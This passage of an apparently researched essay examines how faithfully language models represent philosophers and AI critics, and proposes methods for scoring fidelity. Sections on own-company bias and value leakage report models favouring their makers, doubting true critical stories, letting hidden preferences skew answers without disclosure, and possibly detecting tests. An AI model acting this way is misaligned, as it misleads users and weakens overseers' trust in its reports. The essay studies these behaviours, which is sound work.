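They also examined how answers to different questions go together. Physicalist philosophers, for example, tend to be atheists. They correlated each model's pattern of such links with the human pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest correlation, 0.156, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.089, slightly below the older GPT-4o. They also looked for a few underlying dimensions that account for many answers. Six dimensions captured 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28 to 34% among the simulated ones, so the simulated philosophers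 were easier to group by their views.

### The specialist effect

Much of the over-correlation comes from models linking specialists' fields too strongly to their views. Averaged over the seven models, simulated specialists in ancient philosophy were 68.9 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the sample of 277, the real gap was 1.9 points, so Shi and Haupt list the effect among those that may be spurious. But the sample contained fewer than five such specialists, which makes the 1.9 figure very weak evidence. The gap in the full survey was 26 points, so the models exaggerated a real tendency by more than a factor of two.

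The full survey shows no significant link between specializing in philosophy of biology and accepting the biological view of personal identity, but the four models with usable answers produced an average gap of about 43 percentage points between specialists and other philosophers. The most likely reason is that the names of the field and the position share a word. Some stereotypes are accurate, however. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in philosophy of religion accept theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that link.

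Shi and Haupt conclude that the models apply stereotypes instead of reproducing the patterns among real philosophers. Their evidence is uneven, because even the best guesses about a group will contain fewer exceptions than the group itself. In the invented example, someone who knew only a philosopher's view of the mind couldn't expect to guess right more than eight times out of ten. Shi and Haupt also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. So the low variance, and even the exaggerated gap for ancient philosophy, don't prove that a model is mistaken about philosophers in general. The biology gap is better evidence of a mistake, since a good guesser would have no reason to predict a link that doesn't exist.

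None of this helps a philosopher whose views depart from those of her field. If a model has little information about her beyond her specialisation, it will give the majority view of her colleagues when asked what she thinks. This flattens her views even when it is the best available guess. A model that was trained on her work and associates it with her name might do much better, but this experiment can't show how much.

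Shi and Haupt also tested whether fine-tuning would restore the variety. They took 3,434 answers from the 2009 edition of the survey, paired each with its opposite, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the real one. Afterwards the overall spread of the model's correlations was 60% closer to the human spread. But the model's variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it now gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. It also answered "combination of views" 2,312 times where the survey didn't offer that option, up from 686. They suggest, without testing either explanation, that the training set may have been too small or that this kind of training teaches a model one correct position per question.

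### Right on average, wrong about people

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) report a more favourable result in *Can Machines Philosophize?* They used an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Respondents had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5 impersonate all 535 respondents. The prompts gave each physicist's field, years of experience and type of research, and the position each philosopher had named as their own, such as structural realism.

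On a typical statement, the average machine answer was 8.4 points away from the average human answer for physicists and 8.9 points away for philosophers. The largest gap for physicists was 24.6 points, on the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature. GPT-3.5 correctly showed physicists leaning further towards realism than philosophers of science do, but understated the difference.

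Averages can match like this even when most of the individual answers are wrong. Suppose half of a group rate a statement 0 and the other half rate it 100. A model that answers 50 for everyone gets the group average right but is 50 points off for each person. The real data showed a milder form of this pattern. On most statements the human ratings clustered towards one end of the scale, and on many of the rest they were spread evenly across it. The machine ratings clustered around their average. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was smaller than the human one by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers.

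Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the similarity between an individual and her impersonator "can be limited". They still think a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, because the error bars overlap. That seems doubtful unless the judge saw only the averages, since a judge who saw all the ratings could look for the missing strong opinions.

They also report that the machines were more coherent than the people, and suggest, in a remark they call provocative, that this might make machines the better philosophers. To score coherence, they reverse the ratings of statements that oppose realism, then measure how close together each respondent's ratings are. Someone who rated every statement 50 would therefore get a perfect score. The machines may have scored higher because they held firmer positions, as over-correlation would suggest, or only because their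 ratings were lukewarm.

Directly testing how well a model simulates an individual requires questions whose answers the researcher knows and the model doesn't. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, did this with a survey of Taiwanese voters. For each voter, they gave models five demographic facts, the voter's answers to 28 questions, and the overall proportions of answers in the population. The models then predicted the voter's answers to 14 other questions.

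Predicting the most common answer for every voter would have been right 46.6% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B, the best of three models, was right 52.1% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from examples, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other voters from the same survey. Qwen had no such examples, so coming within about six points of the random forest is respectable. But for predicting what a particular voter thinks, 52.1% is only a small improvement over always choosing the most common answer.

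Ku and colleagues trained a random forest on the demographic facts alone, and it got 47.0% of answers right, barely more than always guessing the most common answer would. If short profiles are that uninformative, poor simulations of philosophers are partly due to the profiles. The random forest also narrowed the spread of answers more than two of the three language models did. This supports the view that lost variety comes partly from guessing itself, since a random forest has no ideas about voters that could count as stereotypes.

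Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The language models averaged 67.2% when predicting which party a voter thought would do most for welfare, which the voter's own party strongly suggests, and 23.3% when predicting the voter's position between independence and unification with China. The second question had eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still reached 56.1%. Shi and Haupt found a similar contrast among philosophers, with models most accurate on whether other minds exist, which hardly any philosopher denies, and least accurate on immortality, where personal conviction matters more than training.

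Giving a model more information about a person helps it simulate them, but only up to a point. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews research on "digital twins", models given a great deal of material about one person. It reports that one set of twins matched their humans' answers with about 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the maximum possible given how consistently the people themselves answered. On new kinds of material, however, twins' responses correlated with those of their humans at only about 0.20 and drifted back towards the population average. A scholar's published work also provides rich information, but people often want a simulation to give her view of something new.

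*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also found the gap between groups and individuals in a test on 30 European countries, with moderate success on group averages and negligible success on individuals.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure how closely simulated people match individual real people, which averages conceal. They treat each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a single point and find the simulated person nearest to each real one. They then take the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated neighbour and divide it by the distance within which 95% have a real neighbour. A result of 1 means that simulated people resemble real people as closely as real people resemble each other. The higher the result, the further the worst-matched real people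 are from any simulated person.

On a survey of American values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A crude method that drew each answer separately, matching the overall proportions but ignoring which answers go together, scored 1.16. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowed the difference, and in some settings a model beat the crude method. None did as well as a statistical method that scored 1.04 by also using the links between pairs of questions. Both methods had the advantage of using data from the people they were imitating. Even so, the result means that a model can give plausible answers to each question but combine them in ways that real people don't.

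### Bland answers

The cluster of moderate ratings resembles a complaint philosophers made about chatbots themselves. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Interviewees called the models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly". The models seemed too neutral and detached to be worth arguing with, and too passive to raise problems themselves.

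These philosophers were judging models as partners in thinking, not as sources on other philosophers, but their complaint matters for simulation because a model that avoids taking sides will struggle to speak for someone who takes them. Nobody seems to have repeated the interviews with current models, and there is little indirect evidence of change. GPT-5.1 produced no more disagreement among simulated philosophers than GPT-4o had, with a variance of 0.026 against 0.027. On the scientific realism survey, GPT-5-nano came within 8.5 points of the physicists' averages, about the same as GPT-3.5. Some small models were openly evasive, and Mistral 7B chose "agnostic" for 53.9% of its answers. All these figures come from questionnaires that allowed only a set option or a number, so a newer model could be much bolder in conversation and still get the same results.

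A bland answer can also pass for a philosopher's own. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors asked Dennett and GPT-3 whether human beings have free will. Dennett answered "yes, you have free will, since you're able to ask for reasons", and joked that anyone who lost that ability would have to go into an institution. Eight of the 25 experts recognised this answer as his, while eleven chose a machine answer that began "That's a huge and complex question" and went on to say that there are different types of freedom. Dennett would hardly have denied this, and neither would most other philosophers who think that free will is compatible with physical causes determining everything people do. GPT-3 had no post-training as an assistant, so caution instilled by its developers can't explain the answer. It may be a very common way to begin a reply about free will.

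## Whether critics of AI are represented less faithfully

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models describe Emily Bender's arguments less accurately than Daniel Dennett's, or AI critics' arguments less accurately than other authors'. Searches of recent preprints found no such comparison, though one may exist elsewhere. Misquotations reported in newspapers can't substitute for one, because people who write about AI are unusually likely to notice and publicise errors. But researchers have studied how models handle criticism in general, and how they treat AI and the companies that make it.

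Models tend to soften criticism whatever its target. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), researchers had six models fill in sentences of scientific papers that cite earlier work, then compared the results with the human-written originals. Critical sentences were the least likely to keep their original stance, and criticism turned into endorsement far more often than the reverse. Three people who labelled sentences by hand found the same trend. Supporting citations made up 41% of GPT-5.1's total but 20% of Gemini 2.0's. Gemini 2.0 was the only model that endorsed earlier work less often than people did.

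The softening was uneven. In background sections, the models wrote roughly half as many contrasting citations as the human authors, but in limitations sections, where convention calls for criticism, they wrote far more. Because the models were filling gaps, not reporting what the missing sentences said, this is evidence about how they write by default and not about how well they read. That default would hurt any author whose work consists largely of disagreement, whether the target is Freud or AI.

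*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a single case consistent with this. Claude wrote a review of 31 papers on food systems, and its first version was "politically correct and non-critical". It treated changes to the food system as technical problems in need of better coordination and neglected the political struggle over them. When the prompt asked for analysis and criticism, Claude discussed the conflict well, so it was able to report it but didn't do so unprompted. Much of Bender's criticism is also political, since it concerns who does the work behind AI and who profits from it. Claude could by default present it as a list of engineering problems too.

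### Critics who disagree with each other

Any comparison requires a definition of "critic of AI", because people criticise AI for incompatible reasons. Some think it is overrated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in October 2025, for example, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is not imminent, and that large language models are "not the royal road to getting there".

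Others object to harm that companies are already doing. In her slides for a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) urges humanities scholars to speak up about "environmental impacts and exploitative labor practices". She lists ghost work, the hidden human labour behind automated systems, among the ways the industry dehumanises people.

Another group warns of catastrophe. In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Geoffrey Hinton, known as a godfather of AI, but also Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). So someone can be critical of AI, in the sense of believing it is dangerous, and still run an AI company.

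Bender thinks that AI is oversold and that it does harm now. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but hard to reconcile with a fear of extinction, which usually rests on the belief that AI is very powerful or soon will be. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender argues that today's tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, and worries more about immediate risks than about human extinction. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC ran an interview with her under a headline claiming that apocalyptic visions of AI are marketing.

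In a constructed example, a chatbot might write, "Critics such as Bender, Gebru and Hinton warn that increasingly intelligent machines could escape human control." All three have criticised AI, and the sentence is fair to Hinton, but it attributes to Bender a fear she dismisses. It also omits her disagreement with people like Hinton, which is a large part of what distinguishes her view. Attributing Bender's view to all three would misrepresent Hinton just as badly, as someone who thinks AI is mostly hype.

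People made this mistake with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper before chatbots had much chance to. In March 2023, an open letter signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for a government moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. It was organized by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit to which Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor, and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" among other research.

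A reader who found the paper among the letter's references would naturally assume that its authors supported the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell objects that the letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and asserts priorities that benefit FLI's supporters. She says that ignoring "active harms right now" is a privilege that some people don't have, and that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru and Bender criticised the letter on Twitter. *Media*, Bender's list of her articles and interviews, dates a joint statement by the paper's four listed authors to 31 March.

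A reference can mislead readers in this way even when its authors, title and year are correct. The letter and the paper both say that large models carry risks, but they disagree about what the risks are, and a citation doesn't show that. The letter represented OpenAI's view more carefully. It quoted the company's remark that "at some point" it may be important to get independent review before training future systems, then added, "We agree. That point is now." This lets readers distinguish OpenAI's view from the letter's.

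A model answering from its training data could easily repeat the error, because the widely circulated letter cited the paper. A faithful answer to "did Bender support the pause?" would include both the citation and her rejection of it.

### Claims that later progress has overtaken

Unlike Kant, critics who say that AI is overrated make claims about what machines can do, and those claims can become outdated as the machines change.

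Bender told students in a lecture on 12 November 2024 that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She added that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random answer when shaken. A faithful account includes the claim, its date and the comparison, and describes later developments separately.

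Language models have become much more accurate and now solve research problems in mathematics. They still make many mistakes on biomedical references, but the better models name a paper's authors correctly far more often than random guessing would.

Bender could reply that "by chance" describes how a model produces correct answers, not how often. On this reading, nothing in the system is directed at truth, so a correct answer is a by-product of predicting words. The 2021 definition partly supports this reading, because it describes how a model works without reference to meaning. The Magic 8 Ball comparison counts against it, because the toy's answers are no better than guesses. A careful account would quote her, mention both readings, and say that progress has refuted the one about accuracy.

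A model could easily misrepresent Bender's critique in two ways. It might update her claim without saying so and write that she "cautions that chatbots can still make mistakes". That is substitution, because nearly everyone agrees with that statement and she said something much stronger. It might also write that progress has disproved her critique, even though her objections to exploitative labour don't depend on how often the models are right, and more capable models could make some of the harms worse.

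Forecasts need slightly different handling because nobody can check them when they are published. A faithful account of Marcus's prediction that AGI was not imminent includes the date he made it. If the account also describes the current situation, it should not suggest that Marcus has already conceded or been vindicated.

Even a model with no bias in favor of AI may give less faithful accounts of some AI critics, because later events have overtaken their claims. The model's training data includes those events, and a writer who knows the outcome finds it hard to report a wrong prediction without changing it to fit. The same might happen to an economist who predicted a recession that never came.

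### AI jobs and AI degrees

A model might also have a pro-AI bias, meaning that it tends to rate or recommend AI more favourably than comparable alternatives. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested eleven models for this bias in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The models had no search tools and little or no time to reason before answering.

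Trabelsi and colleagues first asked 100 open questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. Each answer had to rank five recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average position in those was 1.23, so it usually came first. It was in almost every list about studies and start-ups but only 41% of those about investment. They rightly don't call this bias, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would recommend AI. The questions also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, which seems to favour AI.

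The researchers checked the models' salary estimates against American records of standard pay for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry, year and pay level. The models overestimated pay for the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and for the others by 3.5%.

The most convincing part is a matched-pair test. In 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the job titles and left the rest of the description unchanged. Each model estimated the salary under both titles. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% (95% confidence interval: 8.99% to 11.35%).

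Some increase was reasonable, because in the real records the AI job in each pair paid 2.66% more on average. If a model put a job at $100,000 under its ordinary title, that difference would justify about $102,660 under the AI title. The models averaged $110,170, which is 7.3% more than the actual difference in pay explains. One weakness is that the swap changed the whole title, so some AI titles may have sounded more senior for reasons unrelated to AI.

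A last experiment tests whether the models favour high technology in general rather than AI in particular. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates American programmes in AI, and similar programmes in neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity, had awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI were 28% higher than those for the neighbouring fields. All eleven models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

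Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes but don't test them: much of the training text links AI with growth, developers tell models that they are AI assistants, and post-training rewards answers that sound helpful and ambitious. The training text would affect how models describe AI but wouldn't necessarily affect how they describe Bender's views. For example, a model can overestimate a machine-learning engineer's salary and still correctly report that Bender thinks the AI industry is a con.

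### News stories about a model's own maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) come closer to studying how models treat critics, because they gave models critical texts to discuss. They tested for own-company bias, a model's tendency to treat the company that made it more favourably than other companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mostly from The New York Times and from links on the technology forum Hacker News. They used 25 prompts to have three models from each company, 21 in all, discuss the stories. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the result.

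A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favorable to the company. The answer's overall score was the average of the three. Some models answer more favorably about every company, and some scandals are milder than others. The analysis adjusts for both to estimate how much more favorably a company's models answer when the story is about that company.

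In an invented example, xAI's models average 3.4 on stories about xAI and 3.0 on other stories, a gap of +0.4. Models from other companies average 2.8 on the xAI stories and 3.0 on the rest, a gap of −0.2. The xAI stories are evidently worse than average, but xAI's models still treat them more favourably. The two gaps differ by 0.6 points. Dividing this by four, the range of the 1-to-5 scale, gives a partiality of 0.15, where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the greatest possible.

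The table gives the real estimates, with the last column converting them back into points on the judge's scale.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
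| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

There is very strong evidence of bias for the first four companies and none for the other three. The judge models, which came from the same companies, showed no favouritism. Adjusting for stories that broke after a model's training ended made almost no difference.

For each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased, although the differences were often tiny (0.031 for GPT-5.5 against 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o). Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at detecting that they are being tested. Finke and Casper also can't tell whether the companies wanted this bias, caused it by accident (perhaps by training on their own employees' writing), or had nothing to do with it.

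Several of the prompts bear directly on fidelity. One was "Summarize". Others asked whether the writer was trustworthy and fair, or biased against the company, and whether the text left out something important. A model can downplay a scandal by misreporting the article, by reporting it correctly and then disagreeing, or by casting doubt on the journalist. Only misreporting is a failure of fidelity, and the published estimates don't isolate it because they average over all 25 prompts. The judge's completeness score suggests that omissions contributed, but doesn't show how much.

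Anthropic's models sometimes doubted that a story was real, which is worse for the reporter of a true story than a bad summary. A keyword search for such doubts flagged 22% of their answers about Anthropic stories and 9% of their answers about stories on other companies. Keywords are a crude measure, and the Anthropic stories may have been more recent or more surprising.

The same models sometimes worked in the critic's favour. When a prompt suggested that an article exaggerated a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes refused to help minimise it. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes added, unprompted, that Anthropic had made it and that its analysis deserved some scepticism, which no other company's models did.

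### A critic's post with a company's name added

The AGI Tweet experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses posts by Gary Marcus. A user quotes a post in which Marcus argues that language models won't lead to AGI, then asks how likely language models are to produce AGI by 2035. In some versions, the post ends by tagging an AI company. The tag should not affect the answer, because AGI from any company counts under the question's terms.

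The experiment used three wordings, each with either no tag or a tag for one of six companies, and each model answered every version 1,000 times. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged another company. A higher probability means more disagreement with Marcus, so the model disagreed with him slightly more when he seemed to be addressing its maker. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar effect. The effect in Claude Opus 4.6 was much smaller and came almost entirely from one wording.

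GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates shifted in the opposite direction, with a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, though this difference also came mainly from one wording. A test that asked about the risk of an AI crash and mentioned an investment in one of the companies produced the same pattern for the three companies' models.

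Betley and colleagues call this value leakage, meaning that a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. Most of Claude's reasoning about the tagged posts didn't mention a possible bias, so the user would usually have had no warning.

They caution against using the results to rank models. They developed most of their tests on Claude models first, and kept tests partly because Claude showed an effect, which makes Claude look worse than a fair selection would. A score of zero is also ambiguous. GPT-5.5 may be good at keeping its preferences out of its answers, or it may have no preference for OpenAI. Finke and Casper did find a small own-company bias in GPT-5.5, so which explanation applies may depend on the task.

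None of this measures how faithfully the models reported Marcus's views, because they were given his words and asked what they thought. Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is not about critics, but it is more relevant to fidelity because the models had to summarise research.

The user in that experiment has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another company. Friends say that research favours interesting work, and the user asks only for relevant papers with two-sentence summaries. "Crafting a Job" by Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton (2001) is relevant because it argues that employees can reshape their work and what it means to them. The user might therefore be able to make the new job interesting, which makes the offer look better.

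Claude Fable 5 cited the paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A judge model scored its summaries of the paper from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving), and they averaged 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. One summary stressed the limits of reshaping a job that doesn't suit someone. Another added that a team lead, which was the role on offer, has more freedom to reshape the job.

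This is the best evidence that a model's account of named scholars can shift with its maker's interests. The shift in the summaries was small, and much of the bias was in which answers cited the paper. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an Anthropic offer, which helps users allow for the bias.

### How far the inference reaches

These experiments support the conclusion that models misrepresent Bender only if favouring AI also leads a model to misreport people who don't. That assumption is plausible but unproven. A hostile reader can still report an argument accurately, as Gyges did. The finding that models' agreement with scientific claims didn't predict how they distorted those claims is evidence against the assumption, though the claims were about science in general.

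The inference is also stronger for some critics than for others. Own-company bias would matter most for someone who attacks one company, such as a journalist who criticises xAI and has Grok summarise the article. It has little bearing on Bender, who usually criticises the whole industry. Pro-AI bias could affect her, but Trabelsi and colleagues measured it with salaries and degrees, which are very different from a linguist's argument about meaning.

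If pro-AI bias distorts models' accounts of critics, the distortion should be clearest for those who say that AI doesn't work. Critics who warn of catastrophe may well be unaffected. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, so a model can report Hinton's fears without contradicting the leaders of the industry. Someone can also admire AI while saying that it is dangerous because it is so powerful.

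OpenAI's models favored OpenAI by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, which is too little to notice in a single answer. In any one answer, ordinary paraphrasing errors that change how certain a claim sounds are likely to do a critic more harm than bias toward a company. But across a popular chatbot's many readers, those errors partly cancel out, because some make a claim too strong and others too weak, while a bias pushes every reader the same way.

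Another reason to expect models to misrepresent Bender is that she objects to her field's ordinary vocabulary. Even a model with no bias in favor of AI could describe her views in words she rejects.

But models also have values besides loyalty, and some of these might favour a critic. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. A model scored 0 if its estimates led to a donation half the time, as expected if it ignored the donation, and 1 if they always did. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

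If a donation can shift an estimate of giraffe spots that far, sympathy for underpaid workers might skew a summary of Bender's argument about their labour. The model could leave out her weaker points or make the evidence sound firmer than she did. Developers' efforts to make models even-handed could have a similar effect if they overcorrect. A critic might like the result, but the model would still have replaced the critic's argument with its own version.

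The preference for passages labelled as human-written in the authorship-label experiment is also mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a model can favour AI as a subject without distrusting human authors.

### Misreadings that models may have copied

A model could misrepresent critics of AI without being biased against them, because it learns from what people write, and people often misrepresent them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, found that they often reduce nuanced positions to simple frames. One was "stochastic parrots", which appealed to participants who were tired of hype and unrealistic expectations. Another was dismissing big claims about AI as the "marketing ploys" of start-ups. So even people who agree with Bender may use her phrase to express a general annoyance that isn't quite her argument.

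Her own list of press coverage contains more examples. La Repubblica headlined an interview in March 2023 with the claim, in Italian, that ChatGPT is only a parrot. Le Monde's headline in October 2024 described chatbots that "repeat without understanding", and in July 2025 the Swiss broadcaster RTS attributed to her, in French, the claim that AI is a stochastic parrot with no capacity to reason. Le Monde's headline is close to how she explains the verb "to parrot". The RTS headline extends the phrase from language models to AI. She may have said something like it in the interview, or an editor may have shortened what she said. Either way, a model that writes "Bender says AI is a parrot" could be reproducing a headline quite accurately.

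Copied misreadings and pro-AI bias should usually produce different errors, but the direction of an error isn't enough to identify its cause. A model that copied the headlines would make Bender's argument cruder than it is, for example by keeping "parrot" and dropping "stochastic". A model biased towards AI might instead make her argument milder, presenting it as a worry about how people use a promising technology. But it might also make her argument cruder, because a crude argument is easier to dismiss.

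The two explanations also differ on what should happen when the user supplies the paper. A misreading learned in training should mostly disappear, whereas a bias in favour of AI could still affect the summary. If copying is the only cause, models should represent critics of AI no less faithfully than other authors whom people caricature as often. A matched comparison could check this.

The explanations may overlap, though. If the caricatures that Bender blames on people deeply invested in AI make up much of a model's training data about her, the model can reproduce those people's bias just by repeating the most common account.

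## How to measure fidelity to a person's stated views

Before researchers can compare critics of AI with other authors, they need a way to score a model's account of one author's views. The basic method is to list what the author stated, list what the model says she stated, and compare the lists. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match.

### Listing what the author stated

The author's list should come from a fixed set of dated texts. For Bender's view of language models in 2021, the set could be the "Stochastic Parrots" paper alone. For her view in 2026, it would also need her later articles, lectures and interviews, and the newest statement should take priority where two conflict. The set should exclude headlines and other people's summaries. Whoever draws up the list should finish it before seeing any model's answer, because someone who has just read a fluent summary may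 read its points into the text.

Besides the conclusion, the list needs the author's premises, scope, qualifications and explicit denials, because these are what flattening removes. The list for the passage in which Bender and colleagues call a language model a stochastic parrot might look like this.

| Kind of claim | What the 2021 paper states |
|---|---|
| Thesis | A language model haphazardly joins pieces of language from its training data, according to how probably they combine and without reference to meaning. |
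| Premises | The training data contains only form. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they interpret fluent text as if somebody meant something by it. |
| Scope | The claim covers systems trained to predict strings of text. Steering such a system towards a topic or style does not give it an intention to communicate. |
| Qualifications | The output can seem coherent, even over several paragraphs. What these models learn about the structure of language is an interesting question. |
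| Explicit denial | No language understanding takes place when language models do well on tests designed to measure it. |

The point about steering comes from a footnote that few summaries are likely to include. It matters now because a defender of chatbots might object that developers steer them heavily. Bender and her co-authors propose distinguishing steering from intention by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The footnote doesn't mention post-training, so a careful scorer wouldn't treat it as a claim about post-training.

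The core claims depend on the question. If a user asks how the paper defines a language model, four claims are core: the model haphazardly joins pieces of its training data, probability guides the joining, meaning plays no part, and the output can make it seem that meaning does play a part.

### Splitting the model's account into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to score a long answer. The method breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and calculates the percentage that a chosen source supports. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's test mixed supported and unsupported information.

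Their metric suits fidelity well in one respect, because it measures whether a particular source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A researcher can therefore use the author's own texts as the source.

In other respects, an author's argument is harder to score than a biography. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these roughly meet those conditions. Accounts of Bender's view meet none of them. Readers dispute what "any model of the world" covers, the denial of meaning matters more than the word "haphazardly", and her 2024 interview explains the parrot metaphor differently from the 2021 paper.

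Dating each claim resolves some of the contradictions. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, ..." once the claim is filled in. The claim must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't identify the person, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it gives no time. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes. By the same standard, "she thinks the metaphor is a poor one" should become "in October 2024, Bender said that the noun 'parrot' was not ideal".

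Language models can do most of the splitting of answers into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and the model had missed three claims.

But those answers were about people, science and places, where a claim seldom depends on a "perhaps". The instructions given to the model matter more when the text is an argument. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, uses a splitting prompt that tells the model to keep dates, quantities and negations but leave out hedges. That is sensible for checking facts, but it doesn't work for checking fidelity. If an author wrote that chatbots "may" mislead patients and a summary drops the "may", the splitter reduces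 both sentences to the same claim, and the summary gets full marks.

Splitting a summary into too few claims causes a different problem. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models used to check claims tended to pass a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. These models could therefore pass a summary that combines something Bender wrote with something she didn't.

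Premises need special care. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) examined criticisms of research papers by peer reviewers, who are supposed to have read the papers. Of these criticisms, 15.2% made a false claim about the paper or relied on one as a premise. To check the premises, a language model rewrote each argument as a list of premises, including unstated ones, and a conclusion. The model then translated the list into formal logic, and a program tested whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model tried again. A further step checked whether the result still represented the reviewer's argument.

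This worked well for its purpose. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every reconstructed argument was logically valid, and people rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness. But an author's argument may have a gap, and a procedure that requires valid arguments will fill it. A reference list used to detect a model's undisclosed repairs must not contain repairs of its own. It should mark every unstated premise as the list-maker's inference, and a model that reports such a premise as the author's words should lose the point.

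### Precision, coverage and two kinds of error

Once both lists exist, the scorer gives every claim that the model attributes to the author one of four labels. Either the texts support the claim, or they contain it in a stronger or weaker form, or the author never gave it, or the model has credited it to the wrong person or text. Four measures follow:

Precision = supported claims / all attributed claims

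Coverage = core claims reported / all core claims

Changed-strength rate = claims made stronger or weaker / all attributed claims

Added-premise rate = claims the author never gave / all attributed claims

A model can score high on precision by saying very little. "Bender is a linguist who has criticised chatbots" has perfect precision but tells the user almost nothing about her argument. Min and colleagues point out this problem with their own metric, which ignores omissions and excludes questions that a model declines to answer.

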